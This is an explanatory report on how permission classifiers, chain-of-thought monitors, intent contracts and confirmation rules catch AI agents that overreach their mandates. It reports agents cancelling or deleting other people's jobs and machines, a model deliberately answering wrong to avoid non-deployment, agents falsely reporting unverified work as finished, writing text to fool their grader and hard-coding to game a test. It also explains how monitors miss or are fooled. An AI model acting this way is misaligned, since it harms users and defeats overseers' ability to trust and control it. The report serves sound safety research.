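The classifier did much worse in an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. One was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they might match and how sensitive the affected system was. For each request, a reference answer listed the targets the agent was allowed to change.

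An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the reference answer, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Of the 142 overreaches, 115 went ahead, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. The classifier saw 160 of the 253 actions, and among them it allowed 70.3% of the overreaches and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions.

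In this test, then, passing the classifier was no evidence of permission at all. Acceptable actions passed 68.1% of the time and overreaches 70.3%.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. For example, a command to cancel a colleague's job looks almost the same as one to cancel the user's own. The classifier seems to have responded more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had allowed it. When the requests concerned more sensitive systems, its false-negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

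The benchmark's definition of overreach also makes the result look worse. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests with newer agents and recorded 143 overreaches. Of these, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the reference answer permitted deleting only the user's own.

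A reviewer could not show that deleting a colleague's files contradicted the words of that request, but the deletion was still unauthorized under Anthropic's rule because the agent had chosen those files itself. The high false-negative rates therefore show that the classifier did not apply its own strict default, but many of the actions it missed did not clearly breach an instruction.

### Stating the limits of the request

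Yang and colleagues tested the checkers in three products, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. With the original requests, the checkers allowed 54%, 93% and 80% of overreaches, respectively. The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request and compared how each checker judged the same actions with and without it. For a file cleanup, the statement might allow deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to one software component.

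| Checker | Overreaches allowed, original request | Overreaches allowed, scope stated | Acceptable actions blocked, original request | Acceptable actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures rest on only 24 overreaches, and just rerunning the checker on the original requests raised the false-negative rate from 54% to 67%. The improvement from stating the scope is much larger than that variation. Using a stronger model on the original requests did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

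The statements helped the agents too. When Yang and colleagues stated each product and the scope in all 128 tasks and reran them, no agent proposed an overreach. This is the best evidence so far that a specific mandate prevents overreach as well as exposing it. However, the researchers took the statements from the reference answers, so they contained every rule that mattered, while users writing their own would leave some out.

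Even with a clear mandate, a checker can approve an unauthorized action because it seems harmless. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorized an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the scope stated, it rated authorization low for 76 of 84 overreaches but approved 16 of them anyway, nearly always remarking that the effect was small, limited or reversible. This resembles outcome bias in people, except that the checker bases its approval on the harm it expects, not the harm that occurred. A checker should judge whether the user allowed an action separately from whether the action is harmless.

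### Giving the checker facts without the agent's account

Removing tool results can leave a checker without facts it needs. Anthropic argues that its classifier rarely needs those results, since sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever the agent had just read. But a command that cancels job 4812 does not show who owns the job. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up.

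Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same set of recorded actions to judge. When the scope was stated, the models allowed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. When the scope was not stated, tool results did not help overall, and the false-negative rate across all tasks went from 58% to 62%. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague helps a model only if it also knows that the mandate excludes colleagues' jobs.

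Anthropic's classifier did worse on cases of overreach when it was given both the agent's messages and the tool results. This supports hiding the agent's prose, but Anthropic describes adding both together, so the result doesn't show how much harm the prose did by itself. Extra text can also be distracting. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often perform better with less information. But a checker can also have too little information. A version of Anthropic's classifier that saw only tool calls missed the fewest overreaches, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested because it could not see those requests.

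A company can avoid part of this trade-off by collecting the facts with software the agent does not control. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic misconduct, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about what an action would affect, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved changes, without showing it the agent's opinion of the action. Across Apollo's attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen, the false-negative rate fell from 12% to 7%.

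Some actions are forbidden only because of what came before them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The command doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoice data. The paper proposes keeping a trusted record of tool events and of the data that went into each file, without relying on the agent's description of its work. A log kept outside the agent's harness could supply this record.

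### What the reasoning can reveal

OpenAI has good evidence for letting monitors read an agent's chain of thought. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that monitors that could read the reasoning did "substantially better" than those that saw only actions and final answers. The tests came largely from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything.

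They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it caught by the share of negative cases it left alone. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that catches 90% of positive cases and flags 10% of negative ones scores 0.81. Across OpenAI's models, monitors that saw only the reasoning clearly beat those that saw only the actions, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found action-only monitoring much weaker in two small models with a different design.

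Many of these tests checked for behavior that is hard to detect from a model's actions. In one, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge, then asked it a cybersecurity question. A deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest error, but one model's reasoning included the words "So choose C to be wrong". Other tests checked whether a hint had influenced an answer, whether a model had cheated on an impossible coding task, or whether it was attempting sabotage during ordinary work.

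A monitor that reads only an agent's reasoning can miss false claims in its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its reasoning to disclose that its tools had failed, then presented unverified work as finished in its answer, and a monitor that saw only the plan missed the false report. Monitors that read answers can also be fooled by them. Guan and colleagues found a few cases during training in which text in an agent's final response fooled their monitors. The agent appeared to have written that text to fool the model that graded its work.

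The advantage also depends on how freely the agent writes. *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, a post about the information-access study, reports that monitors that read the reasoning are significantly more effective when agents do not know they are being monitored. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra wrote less when OpenAI mentioned a monitor.

### Permission and motive are different questions

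Whether an action was authorized depends on what the user allowed and what the action does. The agent's argument may sway a checker that already knows both, even though it has no bearing on the correct answer. If the mandate covers only machines 1, 2 and 3, deleting machine 6 is unauthorized however well the agent defends it. A classifier judging permission should therefore lose little by not reading the defense, provided it gets the relevant facts elsewhere.

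Motive is different because two agents can run the same command for different reasons. One may change a test file to fix a mistake, and the other to hide a flaw it introduced. If the user allowed changes to test files, both actions look permitted. The reasoning may be the only sign that the second agent is sabotaging the work, so a monitor looking for sabotage should read it.

Developers treat the two kinds of check as complementary. Anthropic expects its classifier to catch forbidden actions by agents that hide their reasoning, and reasoning monitors to catch agents whose actions look harmless. OpenAI's Codex uses a permission checker called Auto-review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.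 They warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims, and that this risk requires other methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

OpenAI's checker reads different material from Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results but not its private reasoning. This gives it more facts, but an agent could still falsely claim permission in an update. The three products compared on AmPermBench used different models and judged different actions, so Codex's poor result doesn't show that reading updates caused the errors.

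Permission and motive are not fully separate. An agent might write, "The user only named three machines, but nobody will miss this one." That sentence admits that the action is outside the mandate, and a classifier that never reads prose will not detect it. The agent's reasoning can also help an investigator tell whether it made an honest mistake, such as trusting an outdated inventory. In agency law, a reasonable mistake of this kind can mean that the agent had authority.

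A sensible rule is for the checker to accept the agent's text as evidence against permission but never as evidence for it. If the agent writes that the user approved a deletion earlier, the checker should look for that approval in the user's own messages. If the agent writes that the user would object, the checker can stop the action on that basis.

### Using both checks in sequence

A company could apply this rule by running the permission classifier first, without the agent's reasons. A second model would then read the reasoning behind the actions the classifier had allowed. It could stop an action or refer it to a person, but it could not release one the classifier had blocked, even if the agent gave an excuse like those that Howe and Carroll's small monitor accepted.

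Suppose the classifier misses 17% of overreaches and the reasoning monitor catches half of those. The combined false-negative rate would be 8.5%. If the monitor also stopped 1% of acceptable actions, the combined false-positive rate would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4%, more than tripling the number of needless interruptions. A company could use the monitor only for actions that are hard to undo, and review the reasoning behind other actions afterwards.

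Catching half of the missed overreaches may be optimistic, because the two checks could fail on the same cases. An agent that sincerely reads "clear unused machines" into its instructions will write nothing suspicious, and its commands may look routine too. Some evidence suggests that combining checks helps against deliberate misconduct. *Unfaithful reasoning can fool chain of thought monitoring* reports that combining suspicion scores from separate monitors for reasoning and actions detected sabotage significantly better than a single monitor did. But if a company averages the scores, innocent-looking reasoning can offset a suspicious action. The company can avoid this by letting the reasoning monitor add blocks but not remove them.

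The two checks should also give the agent different feedback. Anthropic's classifier gives a reason for each block so that the agent can find a safer method, and Codex does the same. If that classifier also evaluated the agent's explanations, each block could teach the agent which explanations fail. A reasoning monitor can instead report to a person without telling the agent, at least when it flags possible deception.

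Neither check can determine what an ambiguous mandate such as "clean up the old test machines" covers. Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent ask the user when the scope is uncertain, but they did not measure how often these questions would interrupt the work.

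## Does it help to make agents state their intent first?

A company can require an agent to write down how it interprets its instructions before it acts. This would stop the agent from choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards, though it would not settle what a vague mandate covers. In the most detailed test so far, such statements put every overreach on record but did not make overreach less frequent.

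### How an intent contract works

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, split an agent into two models. The stronger one, the planner, reads the output of every tool and decides what to do next, but it can't run anything itself. For each step it submits a short contract, which has three main parts:

- a goal of at most 100 words, naming the exact objects to change, the change, and why the user's request covers it
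- a word-for-word quotation from the user
- a scope, which lists the network addresses the step may contact and the folders it may write to

Software checks that the quoted words appear in the user's messages, that the scope is no wider than the configured limits, and that the goal contains no command. A smaller model, the executor, then compares the goal with the user's messages and writes one tool call for whatever part of the goal the messages support. Its instructions describe the goal as "the planner's claim about what should be done" and say that only the user can authorize anything. The executor receives only the length of the tool's output and whether the command reported an error, not the output itself.

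If the software works correctly, the planner can influence an action only through a contract logged beforehand, so it has to give its reason before the action happens. An ordinary agent can delete something and then look for a reason.

Wang and colleagues compared contracts with five other arrangements. In two of them, the strong model and the small model each worked alone with direct access to the tools. In a third, the strong model worked alone but had to declare its intent before every command that changed anything, quoting the words that authorized it. The model was told that the declarations were logged and that a sample would be audited, but nothing read them during the run.

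In the other two arrangements, the small model reviewed each command the strong model wrote and approved or refused it. In one, a blind reviewer saw the user's messages and the commands but no explanation, much like Claude Code's classifier. In the other, a reviewer with intent also saw the planner's goal and its quotation, which software had checked.

### Results on the original requests

The strong model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and the small one was GLM-5.3-Flash. Each arrangement handled the same 96 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests came from AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues' set of ambiguous maintenance requests.

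| Arrangement | Unauthorized action | Work left unfinished | Completed safely | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 15 | 77 | 9 | 25 seconds |
| Strong model with unread declarations | 10 | 82 | 7 | 25 seconds |
| Small model alone | 1 | 92 | 4 | 11 seconds |
| Blind review | 10 | 76 | 10 | 82 seconds |
| Review with intent | 2 | 87 | 7 | 96 seconds |
| Intent contracts | 10 | 76 | 12 | 179 seconds |

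Some runs both overreached and left work unfinished, so a row can total more than 96. A run that stopped to ask the user a question could also count as unfinished.

Review with intent had fewer unauthorized actions than blind review or contracts, but it also let the agent do much less. The agent overreached in 2 of the 9 runs where it changed something under review with intent, compared with 10 of 20 under blind review and 10 of 22 under contracts. Nine runs are too few to establish that the reviewer improved the agent's choices as well as reducing how often it made changes. The difference between 2 and 10 has a p-value of 0.021, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them and treat their p-values as descriptive.

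Part of the difference probably comes from the wording of the instructions. The reviewers had to refuse any command whose effect they could not determine, while the executor had to carry out whatever part of a goal the user's messages supported. The reviewer with intent refused 142 proposals and the executor declined 4.

The unread declarations may have had no effect. The drop from 15 unauthorized actions to 10 could easily be chance (p = 0.125), and the planner often ignored the rule, with a declaration anywhere in its output in only 14 of the 30 runs in which it changed something. But 8 of the 10 runs with an unauthorized action also included one, so writing a declaration did not reliably stop the planner from overreaching. A company could make its software reject any command without a declaration, but contracts already enforce this, and they led to as many unauthorized actions as blind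 review.

### Results once the requests were clearer

Many of the runs had stalled because the requests referred to part of the computer system by a name, such as "the workbench lane", that appeared nowhere in the system. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request explaining the name, for example that the workbench lane was the queue for development jobs. They left it unclear which objects in that queue the user meant, then reran four of the arrangements.

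| Arrangement | Changed something | Unauthorized action | Work left unfinished | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 35 | 14 (40% of runs with a change) | 61 | 21 |
| Blind review | 58 | 25 (43%) | 39 | 32 |
| Review with intent | 37 | 18 (49%) | 59 | 19 |
| Intent contracts | 64 | 29 (45%) | 32 | 35 |

The advantage of review with intent mostly disappeared. The agent took 18 unauthorized actions under it, not reliably fewer than the 25 under blind review (p = 0.143), and completed far less work. With contracts, the agent completed the most work but took twice as many unauthorized actions as with the strong model alone. The four arrangements differed mainly in how often the agent acted. Among runs in which it changed something, it overreached in 40% to 49% under each arrangement.

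All of these overreaches came from requests about a range of tickets, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". On the 48 requests that identified a single object or ticket, the agent never overreached under any of the four arrangements. On the 48 range requests, it overreached in 29 runs under contracts and finished safely in 9.

Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter executor, which had to decline if it could not tell from the user's messages that the user wanted this change to these objects. It declined 10 contracts instead of 5, and the number of runs with an unauthorized action rose from 29 to 30.

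Another experiment supports the explanation that agents overreach because they guess at unclear targets. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 maintenance tasks, using 32 versions of the instruction for each task while keeping the task the same. In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong object 9.6% of the time when the instruction named a unique target and 75.1% of the time when the target was least clear. Vagueness about what the user wanted done had a weaker effect, raising the rate from 31.9% to 50.4%.

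These results are a good reason to doubt that stating intent prevents overreach, but they don't rule it out. Wang and colleagues used one pair of models and one benchmark, whose 96 requests come from 16 templates, and ran each request once per arrangement. Other models or instructions could produce different counts.

### What the contracts put on record

Contracts recorded what the agent was about to change much better than review with intent did. For each changed object, Wang and colleagues found the command that first changed it and checked whether the last contract accepted before that command named the object in its goal. It did for all 56 objects changed on the original requests and all 181 changed on the clarified ones. Under review with intent, the goals named only 2 of 16 objects on the original requests and 12 of 106 on the clarified ones.

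In all 10 runs with an unauthorized action on the original requests, and all 29 on the clarified ones, the agent stated a goal that included an object it had no permission to change, and did so before acting on that object. A reviewer could therefore find the overreach by comparing the contracts with what the user had allowed.

The perfect score partly results from the design, because the executor can't see the system and so can't choose an object the planner hasn't named. In most cases, a reviewer can also learn the targets from an ordinary command log. Under blind review of the original requests, the commands named 39 of the 54 changed objects. Scripts changed the other 15 by selecting everything that matched a filter, so the commands that ran the scripts didn't identify those objects. A contract identifies the targets even in such cases, and records why the planner thought the user's words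 covered them. Whether this helps people or models judge a run more accurately is untested.

The quotation check also catches a crude form of relabeling, in which an agent cites an instruction that the user never gave. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues imitated a planner that widens its task by adding a harmless request to the planner's copy of the user's message. The software, which still had the real message, rejected all 39 contracts that quoted the added request, and all 33 such proposals under review with intent.

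In that test, the agents completed the user's actual task in 27 of 30 runs under contracts and 16 of 30 under review with intent, and they did not carry out the extra work under either arrangement. Under contracts, the executor could perform only the authorized part of a step, whereas a reviewer had to accept or refuse the planner's whole command. If the planner kept combining authorized and extra work in one command, the reviewer kept refusing both.

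### How a true quotation can support the wrong target

A planner that quotes the user accurately can still apply their words to the wrong object. Suppose a user writes, "Cancel my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx on the workbench lane", and adds that this lane is the development queue. The planner lists the jobs in the queue and submits the contract below. The contract is invented, but the job names come from the benchmark.

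| Part of the contract | What the planner writes | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cancel job-dev-4812-a, job-dev-4819-a, job-dev-4827-a and job-dev-4812-s, which are the user's stale jobs in this range | Names exact objects and contains no command |
| Quotation | "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx" | Matches the user's message |
| Scope | No outside network addresses, and changes only to the job records | Within the configured limits |

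The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to cancel the first three jobs. The fourth job's ticket number, 4812, is in the right range (48xx), but the job belongs to someone else. The executor is told that the user wants their own stale jobs cancelled, and it can check that the number is in range. It can't look up who owns the job, so it has no reason to object and writes a command that cancels all four.

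In this example, the mandate contains three jobs, but the planner falsely claimed before acting that it contains four. The claim is early and specific, but it carries no authority from the principal. A reviewer can prove it false by looking up the owner of job-dev-4812-s. The planner can't then defend the cancellation as a way to free up capacity, because it has already given ownership as its reason. The company still has to keep the contract in a tamper-evident record, or someone could replace that reason later.

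The contract does not show whether the planner made an honest mistake or had already decided to cancel everything in the range. Wang and colleagues tested only cooperative planners, and a deceptive planner could give the executor an equally precise goal. They cite an earlier experiment, Factor(U,T), in which a monitor tried to tell attacks from honest work in AI-written code. The monitor's AUC was 52% when it saw only the plan, barely better than guessing, and 96% when it could read the finished code.

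Wang and colleagues suggest letting the trusted side check the planner's reading against the system itself. In this example, the executor would need to see who owns each job. When the small model handled the whole task on a sample of 30 requests, reading the tools' output and choosing the targets itself, it overreached in 15 runs, compared with 3 under contracts. But choosing targets is harder than checking ones a planner has already named, so this result doesn't show that the executor would misuse the extra facts.

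Facts about the system are not enough if the user has left out a rule, as in the benchmark's requests that omit the word "my". When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, their agents stayed within scope and completed more of the work correctly. The share of tasks whose outcome matched the answer key rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. The sentence Wang and colleagues added clarified only the environment. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that overreach is better prevented when the user states a limit than when the agent states its intention.

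### Making an agent write down a risk

Making an agent write down an answer may change its behavior more when the question is about a particular risk. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt to make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics in general. Kimi often hard-coded instead, tailoring its solution to the problems the researchers had given it for measuring progress. It stopped doing this when the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of hard-coding.

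The post concludes that Kimi showed poor judgment and was not deliberately gaming the test. That is plausible, since a reminder would help a model that had merely lost sight of the purpose. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop, because a repeated question about hard-coding makes the disapproval obvious. The post gives no rates for this case, so the size of the effect is unknown.

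Kimi's task differs from the declarations in Wang and colleagues' experiment in two ways. The harness forced Kimi to answer, while the planner could skip its declaration. Kimi also had to consider what might be wrong with its work, whereas the planner had to explain why the user's request covered its action. An agent asked for a justification may simply produce one. Before an agent cancels a list of jobs, a company could instead ask it which ones might belong to somebody else. This approach is untested for permissions, and the company would have to anticipate the risk.

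### Confirmation rules fixed in advance

A company can also decide beforehand which kinds of action require the user's approval, instead of relying on the agent to notice when it should ask. Ji, Zhang and colleagues found that agents are poor judges of when to ask. The agents they tested acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). How often they asked for clarification depended heavily on the software, from 1.7% of runs for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code.

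OpenAI's written confirmation policy requires its agents to stop for approval before actions such as making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested the policy on its simulated workplace tasks, each of which had a safe solution.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
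| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's misaligned outcomes by more than half and had a similar effect on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. For Astra, the overall difference was only 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. OpenAI trains Astra to take care with consequential actions, so it may already ask in many of the cases the policy covers.

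The largest improvement was in transactions, perhaps because an agent can easily recognize that it is about to buy something. A data leak may be harder to recognize, since sharing a file with the wrong person looks much like sharing it with the right one. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks.

A confirmation rule also makes relabeling easier to detect. If every purchase needs approval and the agent buys something without it, the purchase breaks the rule even if it serves the user's goal. The reviewer only has to check whether the user approved that purchase beforehand. The approval must come from a person, because in UK AISI's tests Astra sometimes went ahead after only automated messages.

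The agent still has to recognize that the rule applies. A rule requiring approval before cancelling another person's job would cover job-dev-4812-s, but an agent that mistook the job for the user's own would not stop to ask. Requiring approval for every cancellation would avoid that problem, but the user would then have to notice the fourth name on the list.

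## What does commitment cost, and how can plans still change?

Committing an agent to a plan takes time, and it can leave work unfinished when something unexpected turns up. In the virtual-machine case, the user listed machines 1, 2 and 3 for deletion, but the agent could not find them. The list ruled out deleting machines 5, 6 and 7, but it did not cover what to do if the listed machines were missing. A company therefore needs a way to change a mandate during a task while keeping it clear that the change was made later.

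### Why no mandate can foresee everything

The theory of incomplete contracts explains why such gaps are normal. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) considers a buyer and a seller who cannot specify in advance everything that might affect their deal. Even if they foresee an event, they may be unable to describe it precisely enough for a court to verify later whether it happened. They can partly compensate by agreeing on a procedure for revising the terms as they learn more.

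A user who writes a mandate faces both problems. Most users would not think to say what should happen if a machine's name is missing. A user who did might write "if somebody renamed the machine, delete it under its new name", but a reviewer could apply that condition only with a reliable record of renamed machines. Covering every case also quickly becomes impractical. If ten things might each go wrong, a complete plan has to cover 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations.

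Hart and Moore also found that a revision procedure is severely limited in what it can achieve when the parties are free to cancel the contract and write a new one. A mandate has a similar weakness if an agent can get a new one whenever the old one is inconvenient.

Loose terms cause problems too. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore argue that a flexible contract lets the parties adapt but also lets each feel entitled to a different result, and a party who feels cheated performs worse. A loose mandate can cause trouble even if the agent doesn't feel cheated, because its overseer and a reviewer can still disagree about what the mandate allowed.

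### How tight should the limits be?

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person deciding how much freedom to leave their future self. The future self will know how badly they need money, but will also be tempted to spend too much. Nobody else can verify the need, so the person can't write a rule that depends on it. They can only remove some options in advance.

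Let c be the amount a person spends immediately, k the amount they save, and θ the strength of their need to spend. U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving. In advance, the person wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k). When the time comes, they will maximize θU(c) + βW(k), where a β below 1 represents temptation. Leaving every option open would be best if there were no temptation, and fixing the amount in advance would be best if the person already knew θ. When they face temptation and don't yet know θ, tighter limits prevent more overspending but make it harder to adjust spending to θ once they learn it.

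The main result is that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, which caps spending. A tempted person with need θ spends as much as an untempted person with need θ/β. At the highest needs, the tempted person would therefore spend more than any real need could justify, so freedom at that level has no benefit. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, the best rule includes only this minimum, and the person can choose freely below the cap.

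Suppose every need from 0 to 10 is equally likely and β is 0.8. The cap should suit the average need of the people it restricts. If it restricts everyone with a need above t, then t/0.8 = (t + 10)/2, so t is about 6.7 and the cap suits a need of about 8.3. If β falls to 0.5, the cap tightens to suit a need of about 6.7. This restrains everyone else but gives someone with a need of 10 much too little.

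Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original paper's results. They showed that the best arrangement can also include "money-burning", in which a person must give up some resources for nothing, even in the state of greatest need.

Amador and colleagues apply their model to citizens who limit a government that knows more than they do about the value of public services but prefers to spend more. A principal and an agent are in a similar position, since the agent learns facts that the principal lacked and its overeagerness corresponds to the government's temptation to spend. This suggests setting a firm outer limit, leaving the agent free within it, and tightening the limit for more overeager agents. For example, the user could let the agent delete machines 1, 2 and 3 by any method but forbid it to change any other machine.

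The model fits agents only loosely. It assumes that the principal knows how strong the bias is, and that every choice lies on one scale from less spending to more, but deleting machine 6 is not a larger amount of deleting machine 1. The model also assumes that nobody can verify the need, but a company can often verify what an agent has learned, such as whether somebody renamed machine 1. The company can then write that condition into the mandate and avoid part of the trade-off.

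### What detailed plans cost researchers

Many economists who run field experiments face this trade-off because they write a detailed analysis plan before they see their data. In *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (2015), Olken points out that researchers usually test many hypotheses and choose later tests in light of earlier results. A complete plan would have to specify an analysis for every possible result, and the researchers would never use most of these analyses. Olken also suggests that in many settings such plans may be less beneficial than people first expected.

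Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, argue that a short registration usually provides the main benefits. They warn that if reviewers insist on strict adherence to detailed plans, or discount everything outside them, some experiments will never happen and researchers will leave interesting observations unexplored. They propose that researchers write the paper freely and publish a separate short report giving the result for each item in the plan. These claims are the judgments of experienced researchers and editors, who did not measure how much research is lost.

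They make an exception for studies in which one party has a vested interest, where a more detailed plan may be worth the effort. This exception often applies to overseers, because those who must answer for an action have an interest in how others read the mandate. The separate report would also suit agents. An agent could describe its work in whatever way helps the user most, while software lists each item in the mandate beside what the agent did about it.

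### What agents lose by planning first

Researchers have measured some of what agents lose by committing to a plan, mostly in work on defenses against prompt injection, or planted instructions. One defense is to make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. In CaMeL, a 2025 design, a planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a complete program. A second model reads the untrusted data while the program runs. The values it supplies can affect which branch runs, but it cannot add a step.

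*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's losses on an earlier set of test tasks as comparatively modest. It then measures CaMeL's effect on 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates work on industrial equipment to four specialized agents.

| Model | Tasks completed when planning freely | Tasks completed with the plan fixed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
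| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

The average loss was 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on average, although Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 did.

Most of the failures happened because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent could add a step if a result showed that the task needed one, but CaMeL could follow only the branches it had already written. Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe failures that resemble the virtual-machine case. A specialized agent could not find data for the requested equipment or dates and returned a close match instead, and the main agent's program sometimes continued as if the data were correct. A fixed plan therefore doesn't prevent substitution unless it checks that each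 step used the right target.

Planning ahead is harder still when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write complete plans with fallbacks for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in CaMeL's earlier tests, and roughly half of each plan never ran. A single plan succeeded on 28% of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed while watching the screen. At least one of five plans worked on 57% of the tasks, but a user would not know in advance which plan to choose.

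Committing to one action at a time loses much less work. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees each web page with the untrusted parts hidden. It writes a short program for its next action before a separate model reads the hidden parts and fills in the details. The agent writes a new program for every step, so it can adapt as pages change.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
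|---|---|
| No commitment | 55.12% |
| One action committed at a time | 53.55% |
| Whole plan fixed first | 13.17% |

These averages come from 400 web tasks with three models. The step-by-step system took about three times as long as the agent with no commitment, though it used only 10% more tokens. The effect on task completion varied widely by model and website. Claude Opus 5's completion rate was up to 13.4 points lower on one website, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 20.4 points higher on another. The whole-plan figure is not a fair comparison, because that agent used an older model, GPT-5, for planning.

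The short commitment is less burdensome partly because it restricts the agent less. An agent that writes a new program before each action can write one that deletes machine 6. The program would show what the agent meant to do, but not a departure from an earlier plan, because no earlier plan existed. According to *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), long commitments risk failed actions when an assumption proves wrong, and short ones need more calls to the model. Stating intent at every step is also slow. A typical run with Wang and colleagues' intent contracts took about seven times as long as one with the strong model alone.

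How much an agent loses by committing to a plan also depends on the work. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that fixed plans should be the default, and estimates that a fixed program could complete 81% of tasks in WebArena, the benchmark from which Choudhary and colleagues drew their tasks. The 81% and 13% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the higher one assumes that websites offer tools with known effects. Most sites don't, so agents have to navigate by clicking. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends full advance plans for uniform systems with rigid rules, and step-by-step planning for systems that change or depend on data. It puts cloud management consoles in the second group, so deleting virtual machines is poorly suited to a complete advance plan.

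### When does a check pay for itself?

Whether a commitment is worth its cost depends heavily on how much harm an overreach would do. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is unauthorized, and that checking every action against a recorded mandate prevents 70% of the harm. Each check costs $0.03 to run. The checks also wrongly stop one acceptable action in 250, about the rate Anthropic reported for its classifier, and each false stop wastes $25 of somebody's time. False stops therefore add $0.10 per action, bringing the total cost to $0.13 per action.

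If an unauthorized action does harm worth H dollars, the check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.7 × H per action.

| Harm from one unauthorized action | Saved per action | Cost per action | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $3.50 | $0.13 | Gain of $3.37 |
| $50 | $0.035 | $0.13 | Loss of $0.095 |

The check breaks even when H is about $186. Deleting a machine that may hold a week of a colleague's work could easily do more harm than that, but archiving the wrong email usually would not. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one action in 10,000 were unauthorized, it would be about $1,860. If the check wrongly stopped one acceptable action in 50, each check would cost $0.53 and the threshold would be about $760.

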